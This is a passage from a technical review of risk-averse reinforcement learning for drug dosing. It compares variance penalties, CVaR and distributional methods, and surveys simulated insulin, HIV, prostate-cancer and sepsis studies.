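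A variance penalty can trap an agent in a mediocre policy. Suppose every patient has a return of −6.4 and the agent uses a plain variance penalty with λ = 0.2. A change that gives one patient in a hundred a perfect course raises the mean by 0.064 but adds about 0.41 to the variance, so the score falls by about 0.017. Giving every patient a perfect course would raise the score to 0, but the agent cannot get there through small changes that each raise the score. Tamar and colleagues prove that their algorithm settles at a local optimum, where no small change raises the score, but they do not claim that it finds the best policy.

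They tested it on a simulated investment problem with a safe asset and a riskier one that could default. Maximizing the mean alone produced a risky policy with higher gains than the variance-limited one. Maximizing the Sharpe ratio produced a policy that almost never bought the riskier asset, and they suggest that other risk measures might be better.

### Penalizing variation from step to step

Bisi and colleagues penalize per-step reward variance instead. Their score is the average reward, $\bar r$, minus λ times this variance. In effect, the agent receives a modified reward at each step:

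$$r - \lambda(r-\bar r)^2$$

The squared distances from $\bar r$ add up over time as ordinary rewards do, so the agent can learn them with the usual one-step recursion. Return variance is harder to handle because it also depends on how rewards at different times are correlated. The researchers used the one-step recursion to adapt trust region policy optimization, a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. In the ideal form of the adapted algorithm, no update lowers the score, but practical versions only approximate this.

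The average reward changes as the policy improves, so the agent's learning target changes too. An unbiased estimate would need three separate sets of courses. Bisi and colleagues use one set and accept a small bias that shrinks with more data. Zhang, Liu and Whiteson's *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration* holds the average constant during each round of learning and then updates it, so any ordinary algorithm can do the learning.

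*Variance-Penalized Markov Decision Processes* penalized variability in the stream of rewards as early as 1989. Bisi and colleagues add a learning algorithm and a bound on return variance, though the bound can be very loose. At γ = 0.99, a per-step variance of 1 guarantees only that the return variance is at most 10,000.

The modified reward can also discourage improvement. In Luo and colleagues' maze, the reward at the exit is 20. With λ = 0.1, the squared term alone subtracts 40 from it, and in their experiments this stopped the agent from reaching the exit. A dosing agent could have the same problem. If its patients are stuck at 14 mmol/L, with an average reward of −6.4, then at λ = 0.2 an on-target reading counts as −8.2, which is worse than leaving the patient at 14.

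### Replacing the variance estimate with statistical inference

Many variance-penalized agents use actor-critic methods. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a learned estimate of returns that guides changes to it. A variance penalty usually requires a second critic to learn the variance, and errors in this second critic can push the policy in the wrong direction. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, from September 2026, replaces the second critic with tools that statisticians use to compute confidence intervals.

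One tool, random scaling, measures how much the value estimate for each state and action varies around its running average during training. The other, bootstrapping, keeps ten extra copies of the value table, each trained on a random half of the agent's experience, and bases the penalty on how much the copies differ.

Both tools measure estimator variance, which is a questionable substitute for return variance. The two often rise together, because unpredictable rewards make value estimates noisier. But with enough data, the ten copies can give nearly the same estimate for a dose whose effects still vary widely between patients. The proof that the method converges requires only that the penalty stay below a fixed limit, so it does not show that the penalty is accurate. According to the paper, the resulting policy will generally differ from the one the true variance would produce.

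The experiments nevertheless show less variable returns. The first used a 12 × 12 grid with a central region where rewards were random but no worse on average. Random scaling cut the return variance from about 3,000 to about 500 while the mean return stayed at roughly 35–40. The second used a simulation of superconducting wire production, built from 58,240 factory measurements:

| Penalty weight | Mean return | Standard deviation | Average of worst 10% |
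|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.84 | 6.78 | 50.77 |
| 0.001 | 57.95 | 5.11 | 50.77 |
| 0.01 | 56.59 | 2.52 | 52.55 |
| 0.1 | 57.03 | 2.52 | 52.20 |
| 1 | 58.04 | 4.16 | 53.43 |

The paper recommends a weight of 0.01 and treats 1 as excessive. But the largest weight has a higher mean than 0.01 and the best result over the worst tenth of courses, despite its wider spread, so someone who mainly wanted to avoid bad outcomes would choose it. Bootstrapping did less well in this simulation, increasing the standard deviation from 4.48 to 5.55 at a weight of 0.01. According to the paper, this is because most of the variation came from chance, whereas bootstrapping responds mainly to a lack of data. None of the experiments involved patients.

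### Variance counts good outcomes against a policy

The main objection to variance, raised by García and Fernández, is that it penalizes unusually good returns as heavily as unusually bad ones. To compare the possible replies, suppose policy P gives nine patients in ten a return of −9 and the tenth −19, while policy Q gives nine in ten −11 and the tenth −1. Both policies have a mean of −10 and a variance of 9, so they have the same mean-variance score at every λ.

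One response is to count only deviations below the mean. These contribute 8.1 to P's variance of 9 but only 0.9 to Q's. The square root of their contribution is the semideviation, which Bisi and colleagues mention alongside CVaR as an established alternative.

Luo and colleagues propose Gini deviation, which is half the average absolute difference between the returns of two randomly chosen courses. It grows in proportion to the rewards instead of their square, so changing the reward scale does not change which policy the agent prefers. They report high returns with low risk in a maze and in simulated landing and movement tasks, where the variance-based methods failed to learn reasonable policies. But Gini deviation is 0.9 for both P and Q, so this objection still applies.

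Penalizing the Gini deviation does help prevent deliberate harm. The mean minus λ times the Gini deviation is a weighted average of the returns, with weights that fall from 1 + λ for the worst return to 1 − λ for the best. If λ is at most 1, no weight is negative, so making a patient worse off can never raise the score.

For dosing, the best reply to this objection depends on the reward. In the diabetes simulation, no reward is above zero, so a policy with a mean return of −1 cannot have a course more than 1 point above its mean, but it can have courses far below. Its variance mostly reflects bad outcomes. With a mean of −10, as under P and Q, a course can be up to 10 points above the mean. The objection therefore matters most when treatment is poor on average, as it often is early in training.

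### Scoring the bad outcomes directly

A designer can instead score a policy by its bad outcomes. The simplest measure is a quantile, also called value at risk. The 10% quantile is the lowest return for which at least 10% of treatment courses have an equal or lower return. It marks the upper end of the worst tenth of returns but does not measure how bad the returns within that tenth are.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes this into account. For a worst fraction α, its general definition also covers cases where many courses have the same return:

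$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_b\left\{\,b - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(b-G,\,0)\big]\right\}$$

The best value of $b$ is the α-quantile. At α = 25%, the worst quarter of courses under P consists of the 10% with a return of −19 and another 15% with a return of −9. With b = −9, the average shortfall is 0.1 × 10 = 1, so CVaR is −9 − 4 × 1 = −13. At α = 100%, CVaR is the mean, and as α approaches zero, it approaches the worst possible return.

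The exponential-utility score counts every course but gives bad returns rapidly increasing weight:

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\beta G}\right]$$

When β is small, this is close to the mean minus β/2 times the variance. When β is large, it depends mostly on the worst returns. The worst-case score depends only on the lowest possible return.

| Measure | Policy P | Policy Q |
|---|---|---|
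| Mean | −10 | −10 |
| Variance | 9 | 9 |
| 10% quantile | −19 | −11 |
| 25% quantile | −9 | −11 |
| CVaR at 10% | −19 | −11 |
| CVaR at 25% | −13 | −11 |
| Exponential utility, β = 0.1 | −10.6 | −10.3 |
| Exponential utility, β = 0.5 | −14.5 | −10.8 |
| Worst case | −19 | −11 |

P ranks higher by the 25% quantile because that measure doesn't account for the patients at −19. Q ranks higher by CVaR when the fraction α is below one half. When α is between one half and one, P ranks higher because the fraction then includes many of the patients who do slightly better under P. A designer must therefore choose α as carefully as λ, though α is easier to explain to a doctor.

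Unlike the mean-variance score, CVaR also never favors deliberately giving patients a bad dose, because making some patients worse off and nobody better off cannot raise the average outcome of the worst-off fraction.

With exponential utility and no discounting, past rewards multiply the score of every available dose by the same factor, because the exponential of a sum is a product. Past rewards therefore cannot change which dose is best, and the agent can plan from the current state alone. But β has no obvious clinical meaning, and the numbers can become enormous. At β = 1, a return of −28 contributes more than a trillion to the average before the logarithm is taken.

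The worst-case score is usually too cautious for dosing because it ignores probability. If every dose has some remote chance of ending in the same disaster, all doses get the same score, and an agent that uses only this score cannot identify the dose that makes the disaster least likely.

Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, study a measure called iterated CVaR, which they recommend for tasks such as planning clinical treatment. At every step, the agent looks at the worst fraction of possible next states and assumes that one of them will follow:

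$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(V(s')\big)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the score of giving dose $a$ in state $s$. Iterated CVaR keeps the agent away from dangerous states throughout treatment, but the caution compounds with each step. With α = 25% and ten uncertain steps, the score depends on courses of treatment in which every step's outcome falls in the worst quarter. If the steps are independent, the chance of this is about one in a million. Over a month of insulin doses, iterated CVaR would be close to the worst case unless α were much larger.

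### Learning the whole distribution of returns

CVaR depends on the shape of the distribution of returns, so the mean and variance alone are not enough to calculate it. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the full distribution. Like ordinary reinforcement learning, it defines the return from the current state as the next reward plus the discounted return from the next state, but it applies this definition to every possible return instead of only to their mean.

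Suppose the returns from the next state are −4 with probability 90% and −28 with probability 10%. If the next reward is −1 and γ = 0.9, the returns from the current state are −4.6 and −26.2, with the same probabilities. If several next states are possible, the agent combines their distributions, weighting each by the probability of its state.

One kind of algorithm stores these distributions as a fixed list of possible returns and learns the probability of each. When a new return falls between two entries, the algorithm divides its probability between them. Another kind fixes the probabilities and learns the corresponding quantiles. To learn the 10% quantile, for example, the agent raises its estimate by 0.1 of a small step after each return above the estimate and lowers it by 0.9 of a step after each return below. The estimate settles where one return in ten falls below it. Averaging the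 lowest quantiles gives CVaR.

An agent that learns the distribution can still choose the dose with the highest mean, even if a cautious agent would not. The distribution also covers only aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in patients' responses. An agent that has rarely tried a dose may learn a narrow distribution for it because it has not yet seen a bad result. Keramati and colleagues' dosing agent deals with this by giving rarely tried doses an optimistic score, so that it tries them in simulation.

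### Why the best dose can depend on past rewards

If the aim is the best CVaR for a whole course of treatment, two patients in the same condition may need different doses. Suppose half the patients have a return of 0 from the first half of treatment and the rest have −6. They all now have the same glucose level and prospects, with one dose left to choose. A cautious dose gives −2 for certain, while a bold dose gives 0 nine times in ten and −8 otherwise.

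| Dose after a return of 0 | Dose after a return of −6 | CVaR at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Cautious | −8.0 |
| Bold | Bold | −8.0 |
| Bold | Cautious | −8.0 |
| Cautious | Bold | −7.6 |

The best policy gives the bold dose only to patients who have already done badly. The 25% quantile of the total return under this policy is −6, so −6 is the threshold $b$ in the definition of CVaR. A patient whose return so far is 0 ends below that threshold only if a bold dose goes wrong, so the cautious dose is better. A patient whose return is already −6 is at the threshold, so any further loss counts in full and only the average loss matters. That average is 0.8 for the bold dose and 2 for the cautious one.

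An agent can handle this by tracking how much of the threshold remains after each reward. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, call this amount the budget and add it to the state. Step-by-step planning then works again because the condition and the budget together contain everything the agent needs.

Many doctors would find the resulting rule hard to accept, since the earlier rewards don't help predict how the patient will respond now. The agent could instead choose the dose with the best CVaR for the remaining return, as iterated CVaR does. In the example, the bold dose would score −3.2 and the cautious one −2, so every patient would get the cautious dose. This second rule treats patients in the same condition alike, but it lowers CVaR over the whole course from −7.6 to −8.

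### What caution costs in data

An agent learns about rare outcomes slowly. A thousand simulated courses include a hundred in the worst tenth but only ten in the worst hundredth, so an estimate of CVaR at 1% rests on those ten. Wang and colleagues make this precise for an agent that learns while treating. They add up how far its CVaR falls short of the best achievable over $K$ courses. With $A$ doses and one decision per course, no algorithm can guarantee a total shortfall that grows more slowly than

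$$\sqrt{\frac{AK}{\alpha}}$$

Without the α, this is the corresponding limit for the mean. To reach the same average shortfall per course, the agent needs about 1/α times as many courses as it would for the mean, which is ten times as many at α = 10% and a hundred times as many at 1%. For treatment with several decisions, their algorithm matches this dependence on α if returns vary smoothly. Otherwise, the number of courses its guarantee requires grows with 1/α², or a hundred times as many at 10%.

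Iterated CVaR can require far more exploration, because rare states may strongly affect the score. Du and colleagues prove a guarantee that includes a factor that can grow as large as $1/\sqrt{\alpha^{H-1}}$ with $H$ decisions. With ten decisions and α = 25%, this factor can reach 512. They also show that, in difficult cases, the extra exploration needed for important but hard-to-reach states is unavoidable.

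For the worst case, they give an algorithm whose total shortfall eventually stops growing, but they leave open how an agent could tell when it has found the best policy. Even 300 courses without a disaster do not rule one out, since an event with a 1% chance per course has about a 5% chance of not occurring in that many. Exponential utility has the same problem when β is large, because a few very bad courses then determine the estimate.

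Estimating variance uses every course, so it generally takes less data than estimating CVaR over a small fraction of courses. But it still takes a lot of data when rare outcomes dominate. With 1,000 courses, the typical error in an estimate of policy C's variance is about 8%, compared with 4.5% if returns followed a normal distribution. Learning a good policy takes even more data. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of an Actor-Critic Algorithm for Mean-Variance Optimization* (2024) proves an error bound that shrinks with the fourth root of the number of policy updates, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many updates. Earlier work on mean-variance optimization showed only that learning would eventually succeed.

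Penalizing variance is reasonable when the return distribution has roughly the same shape under every policy. If returns are normally distributed, CVaR at 10% (the average of the worst 10% of returns) is the mean minus about 1.75 standard deviations, so among policies with the same mean, the least variable also has the best CVaR. Variance also works well enough when the average return is already near its ceiling and there is too little data to estimate the tail. With insulin, a late injection or an unusually strong response can cause rare but severe low blood sugar, so CVaR is the better objective if the agent can train on enough simulated patients. The reward must also penalize these episodes heavily enough to put them among the worst returns.

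## What have risk-averse dosing agents achieved in simulated patients?

Researchers train risk-averse agents in simulation because an agent needs many courses of treatment to learn about rare bad outcomes, and some of those courses have to go badly. Keramati and colleagues designed an agent to learn from fewer courses. It learns the whole distribution of returns for each dose and picks the dose with the best CVaR at 25%, the average return over the worst quarter of outcomes. Its new feature is the method it uses to choose which unfamiliar doses to try.

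### Optimism about untried doses

An agent that always gives the dose it currently rates highest may never discover a better one. The usual remedy is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent gives a random dose with a small probability ε and otherwise gives the highest-rated one. This works, but it wastes many courses on doses that there is already good reason to consider bad.

Keramati and colleagues make the agent overrate doses that it has seldom tried. Let $F(x)$ be the estimated probability that a dose leads to a return of $x$ or less, based on $n$ trials of that dose in that state. For every $x$ below the highest return the agent allows for, the agent replaces this estimate with

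$$\tilde F(x) = \max\left\{0,\ F(x) - \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}}\right\}$$

The constant $c$ sets the strength of the optimism. The formula moves a probability of $c/\sqrt{n}$ from the worst returns to the best possible one.

A dose that returns −4 nine times in ten and −28 otherwise has a CVaR of −13.6 at the 25% level. With c = 0.5, the value that worked best in the diabetes experiments, the shift after 25 trials is 0.1. If the agent has estimated the probabilities correctly, this shift removes the −28 outcome from its estimate, and it scores the dose at −4. After 2,500 trials, the shift is 0.01 and the score is about −12.6. If another dose is better, the agent will have switched to it by then.

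Each time the agent learns from a step, it applies the same shift to its estimates for the next state, so optimism about later doses also raises its estimates for earlier ones. Glucose readings rarely repeat exactly, which makes $n$ hard to count, so a second neural network estimates how familiar each combination of state and dose is. The agent converts this estimate into an approximate count.

Keramati and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy and a finite number of states, a large enough $c$ very probably gives a score at least as high as the true CVaR for every risk level at once. They do not prove that the agent finds the best policy. They let the dose depend only on the patient's current state, not on past rewards, which can lower the CVaR over the whole course of treatment.

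This kind of optimism would be alarming in a clinic, though it is harmless in a simulator. In the example, the agent would keep giving the dose after two or three of its first 25 trials had ended very badly. Keramati and colleagues recommend their method for settings where some outcomes are "undesirable but not catastrophic", a description that does not fit severe hypoglycaemia. They treat avoiding very bad outcomes during learning as a separate problem. In *Bootstrapping Personalized Insulin Therapy via Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Basu, Kondrup and colleagues instead use transfer learning, informed by how patients respond to insulin, because learning each patient from scratch takes extensive exploration that is often impractical.

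### The HIV and diabetes experiments

Keramati and colleagues first tried the agent on a textbook problem, deciding when to replace an ageing machine, for which they could calculate the best policy exactly. The agent found this policy quickly. A competing actor-critic method with a limit on CVaR did so badly on this simple task, despite their efforts, that they left it out of the medical experiments.

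The HIV simulator represents a patient with six numbers. Every 20 days the agent chooses a reverse transcriptase inhibitor, a protease inhibitor, both drugs or neither. The reward depends on the amount of free virus, the immune response and the drugs' side effects. A course lasts 1,000 days and has 50 decisions, while the usual version of the task has 200 decisions, five days apart. The longer intervals made the simulation faster to run but the task harder to learn, since one wrong choice can badly destabilize a patient.

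Keramati and colleagues added noise to each drug's efficacy and reported its size as 0.01. By the usual convention this is a variance, so the standard deviation would be 0.1. That would be substantial relative to the efficacies of 0.7 and 0.3, especially for the weaker drug. The optimistic agent clearly outperformed both an ε-greedy version of itself and an ε-greedy agent built on another distributional method.

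The type 1 diabetes experiments used an open-source version of a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts in place of certain preclinical trials. It contains ten virtual children, ten adolescents and ten adults. Each simulated course lasts ten hours, with meals of 60, 20, 60 and 20 grams of carbohydrate at fixed times. The agent chooses a dose at the start and after each meal, from six levels ranging from zero to the pump's maximum of 30. If the levels are evenly spaced, neighbouring doses are 6 apart, so the noise added to the dose, with a standard deviation of 1, seldom turns one dose into another. The injection can also be up to 15 minutes late.

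Unlike in real treatment, the agent sets basal insulin, the steady background supply that people with type 1 diabetes depend on, to zero and gives only the larger doses called boluses. The basic reward formula penalizes low glucose too lightly, and an extra penalty of 10 for readings below 39 mg/dL (about 2.2 mmol/L) partly corrects this. With the penalty, a reading of 2 mmol/L scores −13.2, which is now worse than the −6.4 for a reading of 14. But a reading of 2.5, which is still dangerously low, scores −2.45, better than a reading of 14.

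The agent also stores returns only between −40 and 15, so any return below −40 counts as −40. If returns fall that low, a very bad course and a disastrous one can count the same, although CVaR should reflect the difference.

### Fewer severe events, but compared with what?

Keramati and colleagues tuned the settings of both methods on one virtual adult and then used the same settings for three others. The agent still learned to treat each of the three from scratch, so the experiment tests whether the settings carry over to new patients, not whether a policy learned on one patient is safe for another.

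They also counted the ten-hour courses during training in which the patient had a severe episode of low or high glucose. The averages over ten runs are:

| Virtual adult | ε-greedy exploration | Optimistic exploration |
|---|---|---|
| 003 | 11.2% ± 3.6 | 4.2% ± 2.3 |
| 004 | 2.3% ± 0.3 | 1.4% ± 0.6 |
| 005 | 3.3% ± 0.3 | 1.7% ± 0.6 |

Optimism reduced severe events by 63%, 39% and 48%, which is a little surprising for a method that ignores bad outcomes at first. Keramati and colleagues suggest that the agent finds a good policy sooner and so spends less of its training on bad ones. The rates are still far too high for an agent to learn on a real patient. Adult 003 had a severe event in 4.2% of ten-hour courses, which would mean one about every ten days.

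Both columns come from agents that maximize the same CVaR, so the difference between them is due to exploration and is not evidence that risk aversion prevents harm. Keramati and colleagues left out an agent that maximizes the mean return because it pursues a different objective, and they call the comparison uninformative. That is reasonable for their purpose, which was to learn a CVaR policy faster. But a doctor would want that comparison, and they could easily have counted severe events under such an agent too.

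The experiment also does not compare the agent with doctors or with ordinary insulin treatment. The count combines low and high glucose. Because the agent maximizes CVaR and has no variance penalty, the experiment does not establish whether patients' returns varied less or their glucose became steadier.

### Insulin agents that estimate their own ignorance

Other designers of insulin agents have focused on epistemic uncertainty. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Type 1 Diabetes Blood Glucose Control*, Yamagata, O'Kane and colleagues (2020) trained several neural networks to predict glucose and used a planner to choose doses from the predictions. When the networks disagree, the agent probably has too little data about the situation. For most of the virtual patients they tested, the method did as well as or better than a standard insulin calculation and deep Q-learning, a common method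 that maximizes the mean return.

In the 2022 workshop paper *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automatic Insulin Delivery in Type I Diabetes*, Louis, Romero Ugalde and colleagues trained an insulin-dosing agent with evolution strategies, a method that makes many slightly altered copies of a policy, scores each over whole courses of treatment, and moves the policy toward those that did best. They report state-of-the-art glucose control and say that the agent rediscovered the basics of insulin therapy without prior knowledge. To make the device safer, they added a measure of epistemic uncertainty that needs no further training.

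Evolution strategies need only one score for each copy of the agent, so a designer could use CVaR as easily as the mean. The uncertainty measure cannot replace CVaR, because it can be low for a dose that goes badly one time in ten.

Louis and colleagues present their work as a step toward clinical trials. At least one of them, Erik Huneker, has a commercial interest in the subject. Diabeloop, which develops closed-loop insulin systems, names him as its co-founder and chief executive.

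More recent work mostly takes the same approach. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) combines probabilistic glucose forecasts with Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one plausible estimate at random and acts as if it were true. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning-based Artificial Pancreas Systems* modifies a standard learning algorithm to prevent catastrophic failures from insulin overdose.

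*Controlling blood glucose variability under uncertainty using reinforcement learning and Gaussian processes* is unusual in directly targeting swings in glucose. Its agent learns from a model in which glucose and insulin fluctuate randomly, to account for sensor errors, differences between patients and slow insulin absorption.

Risk-averse agents for anaesthesia and chemotherapy are hard to find. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (Shiranthika, 2021) simulated dose schedules for young patients, pregnant women and elderly people with other illnesses, but it used traditional Q-learning, which maximizes the mean return.

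### Scheduling a prostate cancer drug

The most detailed recent results for a cancer drug come from Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*. Their agent decides each month whether a patient with advanced prostate cancer should take abiraterone. The drug suppresses only sensitive cancer cells, so continuous treatment leaves resistant cells to grow without competition. Adaptive therapy pauses treatment to keep some sensitive cells alive.

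Doctors track the tumour by measuring prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood. One adaptive rule, AT50, pauses abiraterone when PSA falls below half its pre-treatment level and resumes it when PSA returns to the pre-treatment level. In a pilot trial with 17 patients, the median time to progression was more than twice that of patients treated continuously over the same period.

The simulator follows the number of sensitive cells, $S$, and resistant cells, $R$:

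$$\frac{dS}{d\tau} = r_S S\left(1-\frac{S+R}{\kappa(1-\lambda u)}\right), \qquad \frac{dR}{d\tau} = r_R R\left(1-\frac{\alpha S+R}{\kappa}\right)$$

Here $u$ is 1 during treatment and 0 during a break, $r_S$ and $r_R$ are growth rates, and $\kappa$ is the number of cells the body can support. The drug cuts this number by 95% for sensitive cells (λ = 0.95). With α = 6, each sensitive cell holds back the resistant cells as much as six resistant cells would, so resistant cells shrink whenever 6S + R exceeds κ. Under continuous treatment, S settles at no more than 5% of κ. 6S is then at most 30% of κ, and the resistant cells keep growing.

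The agent sees the history of PSA measurements but not the two cell counts. It earns a reward of 1 for each month before the tumour reaches 120% of its original size, for up to 65 months. It maximizes the mean return, which is the number of months without progression. If PSA readings are exact, the model has no randomness once a patient's starting cell counts are fixed. Returns vary because patients differ, so the agent can reduce bad outcomes by learning from PSA what kind of patient it is treating.

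On 1,000 virtual patients, mean progression-free time was 50.35 months under the agent, 29.58 under AT50 and 15.81 under continuous treatment. The agent used only slightly more of the drug than AT50, treating in 30.3% of months compared with 28.7%, but it switched between treatment and breaks about twice as often.

Xie and colleagues also counted a patient as harmed if progression came more than three months earlier than it would have under continuous treatment. AT50 harmed 28.4% of patients, even though it nearly doubled the mean. The rate was highest, at 39.9%, among patients with the smallest share of resistant cells. The agent harmed 0.2% of patients, even though it had no penalty on harm, variance or bad outcomes. In this model, then, a better-informed policy removed most of the harm without risk aversion.

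The advantage over AT50 depends heavily on how progression is defined. Xie and colleagues count it whenever the tumour reaches the limit, even during a treatment break. If progression counts only while the patient is taking the drug, AT50 reaches 52.60 months, and a rule that withholds treatment whenever allowed reaches 53.79. The learning agent does no better than the second rule. The difference shrinks from more than 20 months to about one, although the tumour equations are the same.

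### The price of robustness

Real PSA readings are imprecise, so Xie and colleagues repeated the test with random errors of up to about 20%. The agent's mean fell to 32.96 months and its harm rate rose to 14.4%. AT50's mean fell to 16.46 months, hardly better than continuous treatment, and it harmed 43.8% of patients. An error that makes PSA look too low can delay the restart of treatment until the tumour has progressed.

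Training with such errors greatly improved the results. With imprecise PSA, the new agent reached 44.49 months and harmed 2.0% of patients. With exact PSA, however, it reached only 45.94 months, 4.41 fewer than the original agent.

Xie and colleagues then considered errors in the tumour model. Its values for the strength of competition, α, and for a factor that scales both growth rates come from the records of only 32 patients. They drew 32 alternative pairs of these values and trained a robust agent against an adversary, a second program that in some months picks the pair that is worst for the patient. For the robust agent in the table, the adversary picked the pair in a quarter of the months during training. Each entry shows the mean progression-free time in months, with the harm rate in brackets.

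| Test condition | Original agent | Robust agent | AT50 | Continuous treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model as fitted | 50.35 (0.2%) | 48.77 (0.0%) | 29.58 (28.4%) | 15.81 |
| Pair drawn at random each month | 45.74 (8.9%) | 53.31 (1.0%) | 19.04 (44.4%) | 16.11 |
| Adversary chooses in 25% of months | 39.12 (12.2%) | 46.57 (1.3%) | 17.92 (45.9%) | 15.68 |
| Adversary chooses every month | 17.46 (29.1%) | 23.26 (0.6%) | 11.65 (65.1%) | 12.72 |

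The robust agent does better with random pairs than in the fitted model because the random pairs happen to have stronger competition on average. The original agent does worse despite this, because it has adapted closely to one pair. When the fitted model is right, the robust agent does 1.58 months worse than the original, and at most 2.22 months worse with the other training settings. That loss is small compared with the harm avoided when the model is wrong.

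But the robust agent performed less well with errors it had not trained on. With imprecise PSA, it reached 38.65 months, better than the original agent but almost six months less than the agent trained on PSA errors.

This kind of robustness also differs from CVaR. The adversary makes the model worse, but the agent still maximizes the average over patients, so a small group could do badly without much effect on its score. The low harm rates in the experiment are reassuring on this point, but the method does not guarantee them.

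### What a simulator can establish

One advantage of simulation over a clinical trial is that the same virtual patient can receive every treatment. Xie and colleagues could identify the patients harmed by AT50 only because they knew how each would have fared under continuous treatment. A clinical trial can compare groups but usually cannot show which individuals would have done better on the other treatment.

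Simulators are also good at exposing weak policies. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained eight algorithms to control glucose subject to a safety limit. They trained each policy on a single virtual patient of a given age group and diabetes type, then tested it on nine others. The training targets were glucose in range (3.9–10.0 mmol/L) more than 80% of the time and a risk index below 5. The index is zero at about 6.2 mmol/L and close to 8 at either end of the range.

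Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on the training patients, keeping them in range 83–89% of the time. On the new patients, all seven missed both targets, with time in range falling by 8 to 13 percentage points, to 74–78%, and the risk index rising to between 5.7 and 6.6. The eighth algorithm kept patients in range less than 40% of the time in both groups.

The new averages still exceed 70%, the clinical goal for most adults. But meeting a safety limit in training did not guarantee meeting it in new patients. These patients came from the same simulator, so real patients could easily differ more from those used in training.

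Part of the problem is that such a limit usually applies to an average. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Type 1 Diabetes*, Baldisseri, Lops and colleagues describe one of their two insulin controllers as satisfying its constraints "in expectation", which allows violations in individual courses. Training on more varied patients should help with the rest of the problem. Xie and colleagues trained agents on a broad invented population and tested them on the 32 patients from the clinical data. The original type of agent reached 48.59 months, about the same as when it trained on a population modelled on those patients. However, the test patients still followed the same two equations as the training population.

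Simulators model rare events least well, and those events matter most to a risk-averse agent. In Keramati and colleagues' diabetes experiment, the worst quarter of outcomes includes only the problems they programmed. An injection can be 15 minutes late, but the patient never forgets it or takes it twice. Every meal arrives on time, so the agent cannot learn to be cautious about skipped meals. Kwon and colleagues write that unannounced meals and acute stress could make the glucose forecasts in their own system fail.

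Simplifying a simulator can exclude even more of the dangerous glucose levels. *Online Inference for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) condenses one virtual adult from the diabetes simulator into a model with 15 states, using 288 simulated weeks under a standard insulin controller. Only one of the 15 states covers glucose below 3.0 mmol/L, and none covers 13.9 mmol/L or above. Such a model is convenient for testing a statistical method, but a dosing agent trained in it would never encounter severe hyperglycaemia.

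The FDA accepted the diabetes simulator for certain preclinical tests, but this does not establish that a policy trained in it is safe. A more convincing simulation would compare a CVaR agent with standard treatment and with an agent that maximizes mean reward, using patients from a simulator that another group had built independently. It would include missed injections and skipped meals, and count severe low blood sugar separately from high blood sugar.

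## What do risk-aware treatment policies learned from patient records show?

Some researchers train agents on hospital records instead of simulators because the records contain problems that simulator designers did not foresee. In this setting, called offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from treatments that doctors have already given and cannot try doses itself. It has little evidence about doses that doctors rarely used, and the records often omit why a doctor chose a dose.

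### The sepsis task

A popular test case is sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids, which increase blood volume, and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control*, note that experts still disagree about the best treatment after decades of research. The records usually come from MIMIC-III, a public database of more than 40,000 patients treated in intensive care at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012.

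The best-known version of the task comes from the AI Clinician, a system that Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. Every four hours, the agent observes the patient's condition and chooses one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, which makes 25 possible actions.

The reward is usually based on survival. *Reinforcement Learning For Survival* (Nanayakkara, 2022) describes a debate over whether to reward agents only at the end of treatment or also give small rewards along the way. A single final reward, such as +1 for leaving intensive care alive and −1 for dying, makes learning slow because the agent gets only one number for days of decisions. Researchers mostly choose the intermediate rewards ad hoc and seldom check that maximizing them is a sensible clinical goal.

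A pure survival reward leaves almost no room for risk aversion. Suppose survival is worth 15 and death −15, without discounting. The probability of survival, $p$, then determines the whole distribution of returns:

$$\text{mean} = 30p - 15, \qquad \text{variance} = 900\,p(1-p)$$

When the reward is +15 for survival and −15 for death, a treatment with a 90% chance of survival has a mean of 12 and a variance of 81. One with an 80% chance has a mean of 9 and a variance of 144, so it is worse on both measures. CVaR never prefers the treatment with the lower chance of survival either. For the sickest patients, a variance penalty is dangerous. A treatment with a 10% chance of survival has a mean of −12 and a variance of 81, while certain death has a mean of −15 and a variance of zero, so any penalty weight λ above about 0.037 favours certain death. The spread of rewards matters separately from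 the chance of survival only when the reward also reflects something else, such as lasting organ damage.

### Telling chance from lack of data

Festor, Luise and colleagues (2021), in *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition*, wanted a sepsis agent to tell doctors how uncertain each recommendation was, and why. Their agent learns the quantiles of the return for each state and dose. Training also produces a range of plausible settings, $\theta$, for the neural network's parameters, and each setting gives slightly different quantiles. With $y_i$ as the $i$-th quantile, the two uncertainties are

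$$\text{epistemic} = \mathbb{E}_i\big[\mathrm{Var}_\theta(y_i)\big], \qquad \text{aleatoric} = \mathrm{Var}_i\big[\mathbb{E}_\theta(y_i)\big]$$

The method estimates epistemic uncertainty by measuring how much each quantile varies between the plausible networks, then averaging over the quantiles. It estimates aleatoric uncertainty by averaging each quantile over the networks, then measuring how far apart the averaged quantiles are.

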